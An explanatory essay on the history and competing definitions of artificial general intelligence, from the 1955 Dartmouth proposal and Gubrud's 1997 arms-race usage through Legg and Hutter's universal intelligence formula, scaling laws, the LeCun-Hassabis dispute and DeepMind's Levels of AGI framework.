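# How definitions of artificial general intelligence shape research, funding and the idea of an AGI race

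## What AGI means and where the term came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system with broad ability at roughly the human level or above. This definition is loose because no more precise one has general support. *AGI*, a short briefing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the common idea as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and warns that definitions vary between sources. Several large developers have nonetheless made AGI their goal, and METR cites statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

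People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, meaning a system for one task or a few related ones. A chess program is narrow AI no matter how well it plays.

### Generality and level

Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, as distinct from how well it handles each one. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator and the first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in a passage of text. The calculator does arithmetic better than any person and can do nothing else, so it is superhuman but narrow. The early language models were barely articulate, yet they were general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, explains that once a machine has language, the set of things a user can ask of it "becomes open-ended". Which machine is more intelligent depends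 on how much weight is given to breadth relative to skill.

A phrase such as "human-level AI" therefore specifies how good a machine must be, but not at which tasks. Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI, told Musser that the human level "is an arbitrary point" and that there is no reason to think machines would stop there. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now confuse breadth with level, and use "AGI" for what Goertzel's circle would call superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every domain.

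Some definitions of AGI set a threshold that a system either meets or does not, while others give it a level, a score or a profile of scores. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes one of each. OpenAI's charter sets a threshold based on economically valuable work, and a 2023 proposal by Google DeepMind researchers sorts systems into levels from "No AI" through "Emerging" to "Superhuman".

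Whether a threshold or a graded definition is better depends on its use. Lawyers who attach consequences to AGI in a contract need to be able to determine whether it has been reached, and when. A researcher who wants to compare this year's system with last year's learns more from a score. Picking one level of a graded definition easily turns it into a threshold, but somebody then has to defend that choice. People who start with a threshold do not always keep it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would "probably not agree on the month or even the year".

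### The original aim of AI

In 1955 the word "general" would have been redundant because artificial intelligence research already had such broad aims. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten men to work from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

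The Dartmouth proposal did not explain how anyone would know that the whole project had succeeded. This is a little odd, because it defines a well-defined problem as one where a proposed answer can be tested mechanically. By that standard, building an intelligent machine was not a well-defined problem. Later descriptions of the goal were informal lists of things a machine should be able to do. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

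In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction to the field that he still updates, Pei Wang of Temple University recounts that the ambitious early projects to build generally intelligent machines failed. Mainstream researchers moved to special-purpose systems during the 1970s and 1980s, he writes, partly because they had realised how hard the general problem was. The specialised work produced real successes, including Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Meanwhile, the general aim became slightly disreputable. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

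Anyone who still had that aim could call it "human-level AI" or "strong AI", but the philosopher John Searle had introduced "strong AI" for a different purpose. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) distinguished the weak view that a computer is a powerful tool for testing hypotheses about the mind from the strong view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things. Searle did not object to the weak view but set out to refute the strong one.

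Searle's refutation is the thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions. The man follows the rules so well that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding.

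Strong and weak AI are positions about minds, whereas general and narrow AI describe what a system can do. Searle's argument doesn't depend on breadth of ability. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant after being served a burnt hamburger had eaten it. The program was narrow, but enthusiasts still made the strong AI claim about it. If Searle is right, even a computer that could do every job people do would not understand anything just by running its program.

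### Gubrud's definition of 1997

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" that Goertzel has heard of comes from outside AI research, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a conference paper. Mark Gubrud was a graduate student at the University of Maryland who, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The AGI Revolution*, had become fascinated with nanotechnology and worried about its dangers. In the paper, he asked how the military balance would change if states acquired machines that could build copies of themselves, or AI good enough to run weapons production without people.

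In that argument, Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take the place of a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples include running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace human brains at work, so his definition does not depend on the answer to Searle's question.

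Gubrud defined AGI by its ability to substitute for people because of his theory of arms races. He argued that people limit the scale of military production and the pace of weapons development. However much they fear the enemy, they get tired, make mistakes and go home to rest, and some resist being sent into senseless wars. Without them, a state would have a war machine that it could order into action "without delay or resistance". Rivals of about equal strength would then each feel pressure to start their build-up first. Gubrud meant this as a warning, and he ended by calling for arms control and an integrated international security system. But the term was linked to an arms race from its first known appearance, well before any company was trying to build AGI.

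There is no sign that Gubrud's use of the term influenced the people who later made it popular. Goertzel writes that he learned of it only some years after he had begun using the phrase, although he and Gubrud worked near each other in Maryland.

### A title for a book

Goertzel describes the second coinage in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and the software developer Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial because it implied that everyone else's AI was not real, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but soon decided it was better than the other suggestions.

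The title page of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a chapter for the collection, gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. "Artificial general intelligence" was therefore part of the planned subtitle before it became the title, a detail missing from the recollection above.

Goertzel and Pennachin also considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using in nearly the sense they wanted. They objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needlessly insulting name for other people's systems, such as Deep Blue, which played chess very strongly. They also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" in Searle's sense. "AGI" had the advantage of containing the familiar "AI", and it echoed the "g factor" from psychology. Psychologists have long observed that people who do well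 on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many attribute this to a single underlying quantity, g, which IQ tests are meant to measure.

The idea of general intelligence is itself disputed. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that tests of general intelligence reflect current cultural values and conditions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denied that general intelligence exists at all, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for example, are poor long-term planners for much the same reason that they learn quickly and flexibly.

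Goertzel had reservations about every word of the name. "Artificial" suggests a tool, and he did not think of AGI only as a tool. He thought no real system would ever be totally "general", though some are more general than others, and he later published a formal definition that separates the generality of an intelligence from its degree. He also points out that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of "intelligence". Legg and Hutter later proposed a mathematical definition of their own. Goertzel kept the name anyway because it was catching on.

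### From a research community to company goals

The book came out in 2006. In May of that year about forty researchers met for a workshop. Its published proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Wang, 2007), place it in Washington, DC. A regular conference began at the University of Memphis in March 2008, and Wang, Goertzel and Franklin edited its proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008). A journal started in 2009, and the group set up its own society.

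Wang, who took part from the start, writes that the participants in the book and the workshop had no consensus on what AGI was or how to achieve it, but agreed that researchers should study intelligence as a whole rather than in pieces. To many of them, he writes, AGI was simply the original AI, and they added the "G" to set their work apart from the problem-specific projects that had come to be called AI. The term thus distinguished a group of researchers years before anybody could have used it to classify a machine. The group founded its own conferences and journal because mainstream AI did not widely accept its outlook.

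People who were around at the time remember the term's purpose differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute sees it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal after a period when researchers seemed absorbed in training computers to master single tasks. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who was working in AI then, regards it as "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time on limited aims, some of which, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence. Both accounts can be true, since a term that unites some researchers can also exclude others. "Real AI", the title Goertzel thought too provocative, would have excluded them more bluntly.

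Even within the group, the "G" had several meanings, and members did not have to agree on one. Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that they meant a system with the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience. Other researchers meant all the problems that humans can solve, which is the most familiar sense today and the one that makes large language models look like the right path. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, concerns all computable problems, and is exact but impossible to run. Wang's own system, NARS, is supposed to *try* any problem that it can represent, with no guarantee of success. Critics took the "G" to mean a machine that solves all problems, a reading that Wang calls naive and says no AGI researcher had proposed.

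The vagueness of "AGI" mattered less when the term was mainly the name of a kind of research. Wang and Goertzel still use it that way in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 volume, where AGI refers to research and development that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability. Most fields get by with a vague name, but the vagueness causes more problems when the same word denotes a finished product that someone promises to deliver.

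That change came when companies took up the goal. Legg, who had suggested the term, helped make AGI a corporate aim by co-founding DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. A profile on the website of SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, describes his co-founder Demis Hassabis hesitating before he said "AGI" at a conference in August 2010, as he announced that he would talk about approaches to building it. OpenAI put the term in its charter in 2018, with its own definition, and by then companies could state the goal without embarrassment. Wang now finds that many people, influenced by the media and large companies, treat "AGI" and "large language model" as the same thing and don't know that "AGI" had other meanings.

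### What an operational definition must supply

An operational definition states what to measure and what result would count. For AGI, it has to include a set of tasks, since nobody can test "most cognitive tasks" without a list or a way to draw a sample. It has to specify a comparison group, because "human" could mean an average adult, a trained professional or the best specialist in the world, and these are very different standards. It also has to set a threshold for how many of the tasks the machine must match the group on, and by what margin. A graded definition needs a threshold for each step. Someone also has to judge the result.

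The "coffee test", which people often attribute to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The task is clear, the implied comparison is with more or less any adult, and almost anyone could judge the result. But because it is the only task, a robot that could make coffee in any kitchen and do nothing else would count as general. Gubrud's definition, by contrast, covers an enormous range of work, but he didn't say how to sample that range, give a figure for how closely a system must rival the brain, or name a judge.

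Later and more careful proposals also leave gaps. The Google DeepMind researchers grade systems by comparing them with people, from unskilled to highly skilled, which improves on the term "human-level". But as Scientific American notes, their paper does not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must handle to count as general rather than narrow, or how to set the human baseline. Meredith Ringel Morris, the paper's lead author, calls the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

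The tasks used to define AGI can also change without announcement. Mitchell notes that as robots continued to struggle with handling objects, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. A system could meet this newer definition without being able to grease a car, which Minsky required, or run a mine, which Gubrud required.

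Even a clear task list does not guarantee that a test measures the right thing. Researchers usually compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some popular benchmarks are exams for humans, such as the bar exam. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do much other legal work. Mitchell objects that the same score from a machine does not justify the same inference, because the machine may be repeating material from its training data. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

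The part most often missing from definitions of AGI is who judges whether it has been achieved. Wang considers any claim that someone has achieved AGI only a personal opinion, because there is no consensus on how to evaluate it. In September 2026, the chief executive of Nvidia and the president of OpenAI declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

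## Intelligence as a single quantity that grows with scale

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives one of the few exact definitions of machine intelligence, and the definition makes no reference to people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to humans, dogs, robots and chatbots alike, so they could not base it on exams or jobs. They reduced definitions by psychologists and AI researchers to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned this phrase into a formula that gives every possible agent a score.

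This definition is graded, with no point at which a system becomes AGI. Legg and Hutter meant it as a goal as well as a measure. In an earlier abstract, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), they wrote that it "also describes what we want to achieve in machines".

### The formula

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a maze. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent isn't told its goal and has to work it out from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

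In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. It then sees the result and wins a dollar if it guessed right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one. If they are heavily biased, an agent that notices the bias will do better than one that keeps guessing one. Legg and Hutter think practically any game, problem or test fits this scheme.

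The score is a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence". E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which gives that environment a weight of 2^(−K(μ)).

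Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of a thing. A short program can print a trillion zeros, so that string has low complexity. A trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string is likely to produce them. The length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs.

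Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58. Since 10 is the correct answer on an IQ test, such tests implicitly test for Occam's razor. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple environments carry most of the weight.

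An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an extremely intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. This world is trivially easy, but it gets a low weight because it is complex.

The formula ranks some familiar systems in an intuitive way. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and the machine fails at almost everything else. A crude program that records which actions tend to bring rewards would score higher because it can exploit some regularity in many environments. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

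Nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Being sure that a program is the shortest one for its task requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs never stop running, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they have offered a definition rather than a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is exact even though a statistician can check a sequence for only so many patterns. If researchers defined randomness by a fixed set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence based on a fixed set of tasks would have the same flaw.

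They also leave efficiency out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent. Under their definition, a machine that succeeded by looking up answers in an extremely large table would get full credit. Wang, by contrast, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, makes efficiency in learning central to his definition.

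### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there were only two environments, A and B. On a certain reference machine, the shortest description of A takes 3 bits and that of B takes 5, so A has a weight of 2⁻³, or 1/8, and B has a weight of 2⁻⁵, or 1/32. If agent 1 scores 1 in A and 0 in B, and agent 2 scores 0 in A and 1 in B, agent 1 is four times as intelligent as agent 2 by this measure. On another reference machine, the two description lengths might be swapped, which would reverse the ranking.

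| Reference machine | Weight of A | Weight of B | Agent 1's score | Agent 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes 3 bits, B takes 5 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| A takes 5 bits, B takes 3 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

The two agents are the same as before, and only the language used to describe the environments has changed. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) gives a more realistic example. A reference machine that resembled the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one that resembled Prolog would give more weight to environments built from logical rules. A developer who wanted a high score would work on whichever kind carried more weight.

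One reference machine can always imitate another by running a translating program, so switching machines changes any complexity by at most the program's length. This limits how far the weights can move, but each bit can double or halve a weight, so even a 20-bit program allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a new reference machine could change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents, as long as the machines were simple.

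Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem can get. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they constructed reference machines that give a single environment nearly all the weight. In one such environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other leads to full reward for ever. AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, then scores close to zero. In another, an agent gets its normal rewards while it follows a chosen rule of behaviour, and none after it first breaks the rule. With the right machine, any rule that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores almost as high as possible. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

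Their proofs concern machines built to cause trouble, which they call unnatural. The proofs do not show that two sensible reference machines would disagree much about two real systems, but it is hard to say what makes a machine sensible. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt to find the most natural machine mathematically, which failed because the distribution it was meant to find does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine. That limits the bias, but somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

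Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes the more fundamental objection that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of software, when success depends jointly on the software, the hardware that runs it and the world in which someone judges the result. Changing the hardware or the judge can change the outcome even if the program stays the same. Whether or not he is right, the formula yields a single number only after someone has decided how much each environment matters, which is why some critics say that such measures hide value judgments.

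### Many environments, one agent

Even so, the formula suggests a practical method of building many different environments, putting the same agent into all of them and adding up its rewards. Legg and Veness tried almost exactly this. They generated random programs in a programming language with only eight basic symbols, and treated each program as an environment. They produced the programs bit by bit at random, which made short ones more common, so the sampling itself supplied the formula's weights. They discarded programs that ran for too long, and arranged the rewards so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They called the agent's average reward over the sample its "Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient".

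Random programs make dull environments, and other researchers preferred games designed by people. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposed testing agents on games, using Legg and Hutter's measure as the theoretical basis. The platform that researchers widely adopted came from the University of Alberta, where Veness also worked. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues connected AI programs to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. An agent receives the picture on the screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions and gets its reward from the score.

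Bellemare and colleagues wanted environments that were varied, interesting and independent of the researchers, since people who design their own tests may tailor them to their own methods. They tuned their agents on five games and tested them on fifty others chosen at random from a list. Their learning agents did better than simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random, in 40 of the 55 games, but no method did well in all of them. They cite Hutter's and Legg's theoretical work among attempts to formalise general competence, and argue that formal measures, including Legg and Veness's, need much more work before they are as practical as human-designed games.

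Using games did not remove the problem of weights. A point in one game is not worth the same as a point in another, so Bellemare and colleagues rescaled the scores before combining them. When they averaged the rescaled scores, one method looked much better than the rest, entirely because of its results in the game *Zaxxon*. The advantage disappeared when they took the median instead. The comparison therefore depended on the choice of statistic, just as it depends on the choice of reference machine in the theory.

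DeepMind's first well-known result used this platform. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a neural network on seven games, giving it only the screen images, the rewards, the signal that a game had ended and the list of possible actions. The network learned to estimate how much future reward each action would bring. It beat all previous methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. The team used the same network design, learning method and settings for every game but trained a separate copy of the network for each, so the "one agent" was a general learning method rather than a single trained system that could play all the games.

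By 2015 the team had extended the work to 49 games and reported performance comparable to a professional games tester's. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* presented this as the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could learn a wide variety of tasks from raw images. The team scored each game on a scale where random play was 0 per cent and the professional tester's performance was 100 per cent. Legg and Hutter had avoided using humans as the standard on principle, but it gave the Atari researchers an easy way to put different games on a common scale.

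Later work pursued both higher scores and more environments. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) credits the platform with encouraging researchers to build more generally competent agents. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) explain in *Agent57* that earlier agents had achieved good averages by doing outstandingly well on many games, despite doing very poorly on a few of the hardest. Agent57 learned a family of strategies, from highly exploratory ones to ones that only exploited what it already knew, and chose among them during training. Google DeepMind (2021) then described XLand, a collection of games that agents play in many different simulated 3D worlds. Agent57 passed a demanding test of breadth by the standards of 2012, but a system that plays Atari games clearly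 cannot do most human work.

DeepMind's own texts document links to Legg and Hutter's formula through people and ideas, but they do not show that the company derived a plan from it. Legg co-founded DeepMind, and his 2011 paper with Veness lists it as his affiliation. The 2013 Atari paper states its goal as a single agent that can learn as many of the games as possible, and its introduction does not mention universal intelligence. The team's fuller 2015 account cites Legg and Hutter's paper, and its authors include Legg, Veness and Bellemare. The most direct claim of influence, that the formal work "guides the strategy at DeepMind", comes from a personal website, razcle, and not from the company. DeepMind's goal closely resembles the ideas behind the formula, but the wish for one learner that could handle many tasks was older than the formula and also common outside DeepMind.

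### From universal to scalable

The formula does not show how to build an agent with a high score, and AIXI is of little help because it would need unlimited computing power. The idea that intelligence grows as developers use more computing power, more data and larger models is a separate claim. Bennett classes AIXI as an attempt to maximise simplicity and large language models as an attempt to maximise resources.

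The best-known statement of the case for resources is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a subject. The lesson is bitter because researchers are usually proudest of the knowledge they built in. One of his examples is chess, where a computer using massive search defeated Kasparov.

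The chess example also shows that a general method can produce a narrow machine. Search works on many kinds of problems, but Deep Blue only played chess. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which Bennett cites as a triumph of scale, is also a specialised tool. Sutton's lesson is about which methods work best in the long run. Concluding that scale will lead to AGI requires the further assumption that it will produce breadth as well as skill.

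Language models made that assumption more plausible, because a large collection of text covers a very wide range of subjects. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published what they called scaling laws for these models. They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of data and measured how well each predicted text. The prediction error fell smoothly as model size, data or computing power increased, as long as the other factors were not a bottleneck.

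A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gave the piece that actually came next a probability of 1/2, its error is 1 bit, and if it gave it 1/8, the error is 3 bits. The model's loss is its average error over a long text. This is also very nearly the average number of bits per piece that a computer would need to store the text if it used the model to compress it, so a model that predicts the text better also compresses it better.

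The smooth fall follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in, say, computing power multiplies the loss by about the same factor. If that factor were 0.9, to take an illustrative figure, the first tenfold increase would remove 10 per cent of the loss and the next would remove 10 per cent of what was left. Progress is predictable, but each step requires ten times as much computing power as the last and reduces the loss by slightly less.

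Legg and Hutter had already considered compression as a test of intelligence in 2007. The best programs could then compress English text to about 1.5 bits per character, while people achieved about 1 bit by using their knowledge of the world to guess what comes next. A prize named after Hutter rewarded better compression of a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia. Legg and Hutter found the measure attractive because it was easy to compute, but noted that it was unclear whether a powerful compressor would readily become a general-purpose AI. They observed that a young child knows a great deal about how to get around in the world but very little that would help to compress an encyclopedia. They preferred tests in which the agent has to act, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

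Their doubt reflects the difference between what the scaling laws established and what people inferred from them. The researchers measured a regular relationship between resources and prediction error, for particular kinds of model and text and over a certain range of sizes. They did not measure general intelligence. The scaling hypothesis adds that lower prediction error will keep bringing broader and better abilities, until enlarging such systems is enough to produce AGI. A smooth curve for prediction error does not show where on it a given ability will appear, if at all, and does not guarantee that the trend will continue beyond the sizes already tried.

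Good evidence supports part of the hypothesis. Larger language models could do many things that nobody had specifically trained them to do. Bennett, who is generally critical of scaling, grants that GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, could write essays and computer code. He objects that the gains diminish, the energy bills are huge and the models need far too many examples to learn anything, which makes them weak on unusual problems. He accepts that scale may work eventually, but complains that this claim depends entirely on the word "eventually".

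Newer systems do not cleanly test the scaling hypothesis. Bennett points out that o3, an OpenAI model designed to reason step by step, combines the approximate pattern-learning of a language model with a more structured process. If such a system does well, the result is due partly to scale and partly to the additional methods. This matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a bigger model or a different one. Someone who accepts Sutton's lesson could fairly reply that the additional methods are also general and improve with more computing power. But that reply makes the hypothesis broader than the one the 2020 curves supported, and harder to refute.

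Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejects the narrower version. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a May 2025 interview in which he said that "just scaling up" large language models would not lead to human-level AI. By the end of that year, when he was about to leave his research post at Meta, he was also attacking the idea of general intelligence.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

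In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and its apparent generality is an illusion. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he gave the example of chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore many sequences of moves. Sullivan (2025), covering his remarks for Fast Company, noted that AI companies had used the quest for AGI to win investment and charm policymakers.

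Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a general system's architecture could, in principle, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought human brains and today's large AI models come close to this. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

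LeCun then narrowed his complaint to "the use of 'general' to mean 'human level'", according to Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash*. In a later paper, he and his co-authors proposed replacing AGI with the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence". The Decoder reports that they argue the human brain, even under ideal conditions, covers only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

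Much of this disagreement is about which problems to count. The "no free lunch" theorems show, roughly, that no learning method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. By that standard nothing is general, including humans. If one counts only the problems that arise in human life, people look very general, as one would expect from a list chosen that way. The theorems do not apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, because it gives simple environments more weight. Even so, Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that the human brain is "quite specialised" and might not score much higher on their measure than some learning algorithms. That view is close to LeCun's, although Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

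Hassabis's argument about what a system could learn in principle does not settle the question either. Given enough time and memory, an ordinary laptop can carry out any computation, and nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. The ability to *learn* anything computable is a much stronger property, but if it requires unlimited time, memory and data, we can infer little from it about what a brain or an AI model will learn in practice. His point about inventing chess is better, because people actually did invent it, in circumstances very unlike those in which their brains evolved.

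The exchange therefore shows that "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a range of problems and how much each counts. It does not settle whether scaling will produce AGI, a question on which the two men disagreed less than their tone suggested. At Davos in January 2026, a month after the quarrel, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and Fortune (2026) reported that both he and LeCun doubted that large language models were the way to reach it.

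## Definitions that compare machines with human abilities

One way to decide which problems count is to choose the ones that people can solve. Legg and Hutter deliberately left people out of their formula, but Legg later co-wrote two frameworks at Google DeepMind for comparing machines with people directly. A group led by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, published another in 2025.

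*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) justifies the human standard by calling people the only existing example of general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the newer of the two DeepMind frameworks, adds that a system with every human cognitive ability would have countless uses, and that psychologists and neuroscientists have studied those abilities for decades. Human scores also provide a common scale for different tasks, as with the Atari games.

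### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues published *Levels of AGI* in 2023 to offer a common vocabulary for progress, similar to the standard levels of driving automation, which describe how much of the driving a car does. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that each level could have its own measurements, risks and ways for people to work with the system.

The framework is a grid that classifies systems by performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which they reach a chosen level of performance.

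| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. Morris and colleagues would compare a program's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

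Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example of Virtuoso narrow AI, while the general systems of about 2024 had reached only "Emerging AGI". Because this label contains the word "AGI", two people who agree on a system's level can still disagree about whether AGI exists.

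To be rated general, a system must reach the required percentile on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system that does better than 60 per cent of skilled adults at 95 out of 100 tasks is therefore general at the Competent level but not at the Expert level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five degrees instead, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how diverse those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general. Both changes help classify systems that are good at several kinds of work but not the majority.

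Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so Searle's question about understanding doesn't arise. They put autonomy on a separate scale from ability, whereas OpenAI's later five levels combine them. The autonomy scale runs from an AI that people use as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. A hospital could use a system with Expert-level ability only as a consultant, leaving doctors free to ignore its advice.

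### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to test. Hendrycks and his co-authors started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, a list of human abilities that psychologists had drawn up. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had discussed using the model for machines a decade earlier, and warned that researchers who switch from testing tasks to testing abilities no longer have clearly defined tasks.

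The CHC model is based on correlations between test scores. Psychologists give many people many short tests, then use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating lists of digits are usually also good at repeating lists of words, but not especially good at rotating shapes in their heads, the two repetition tests probably draw on a shared ability.

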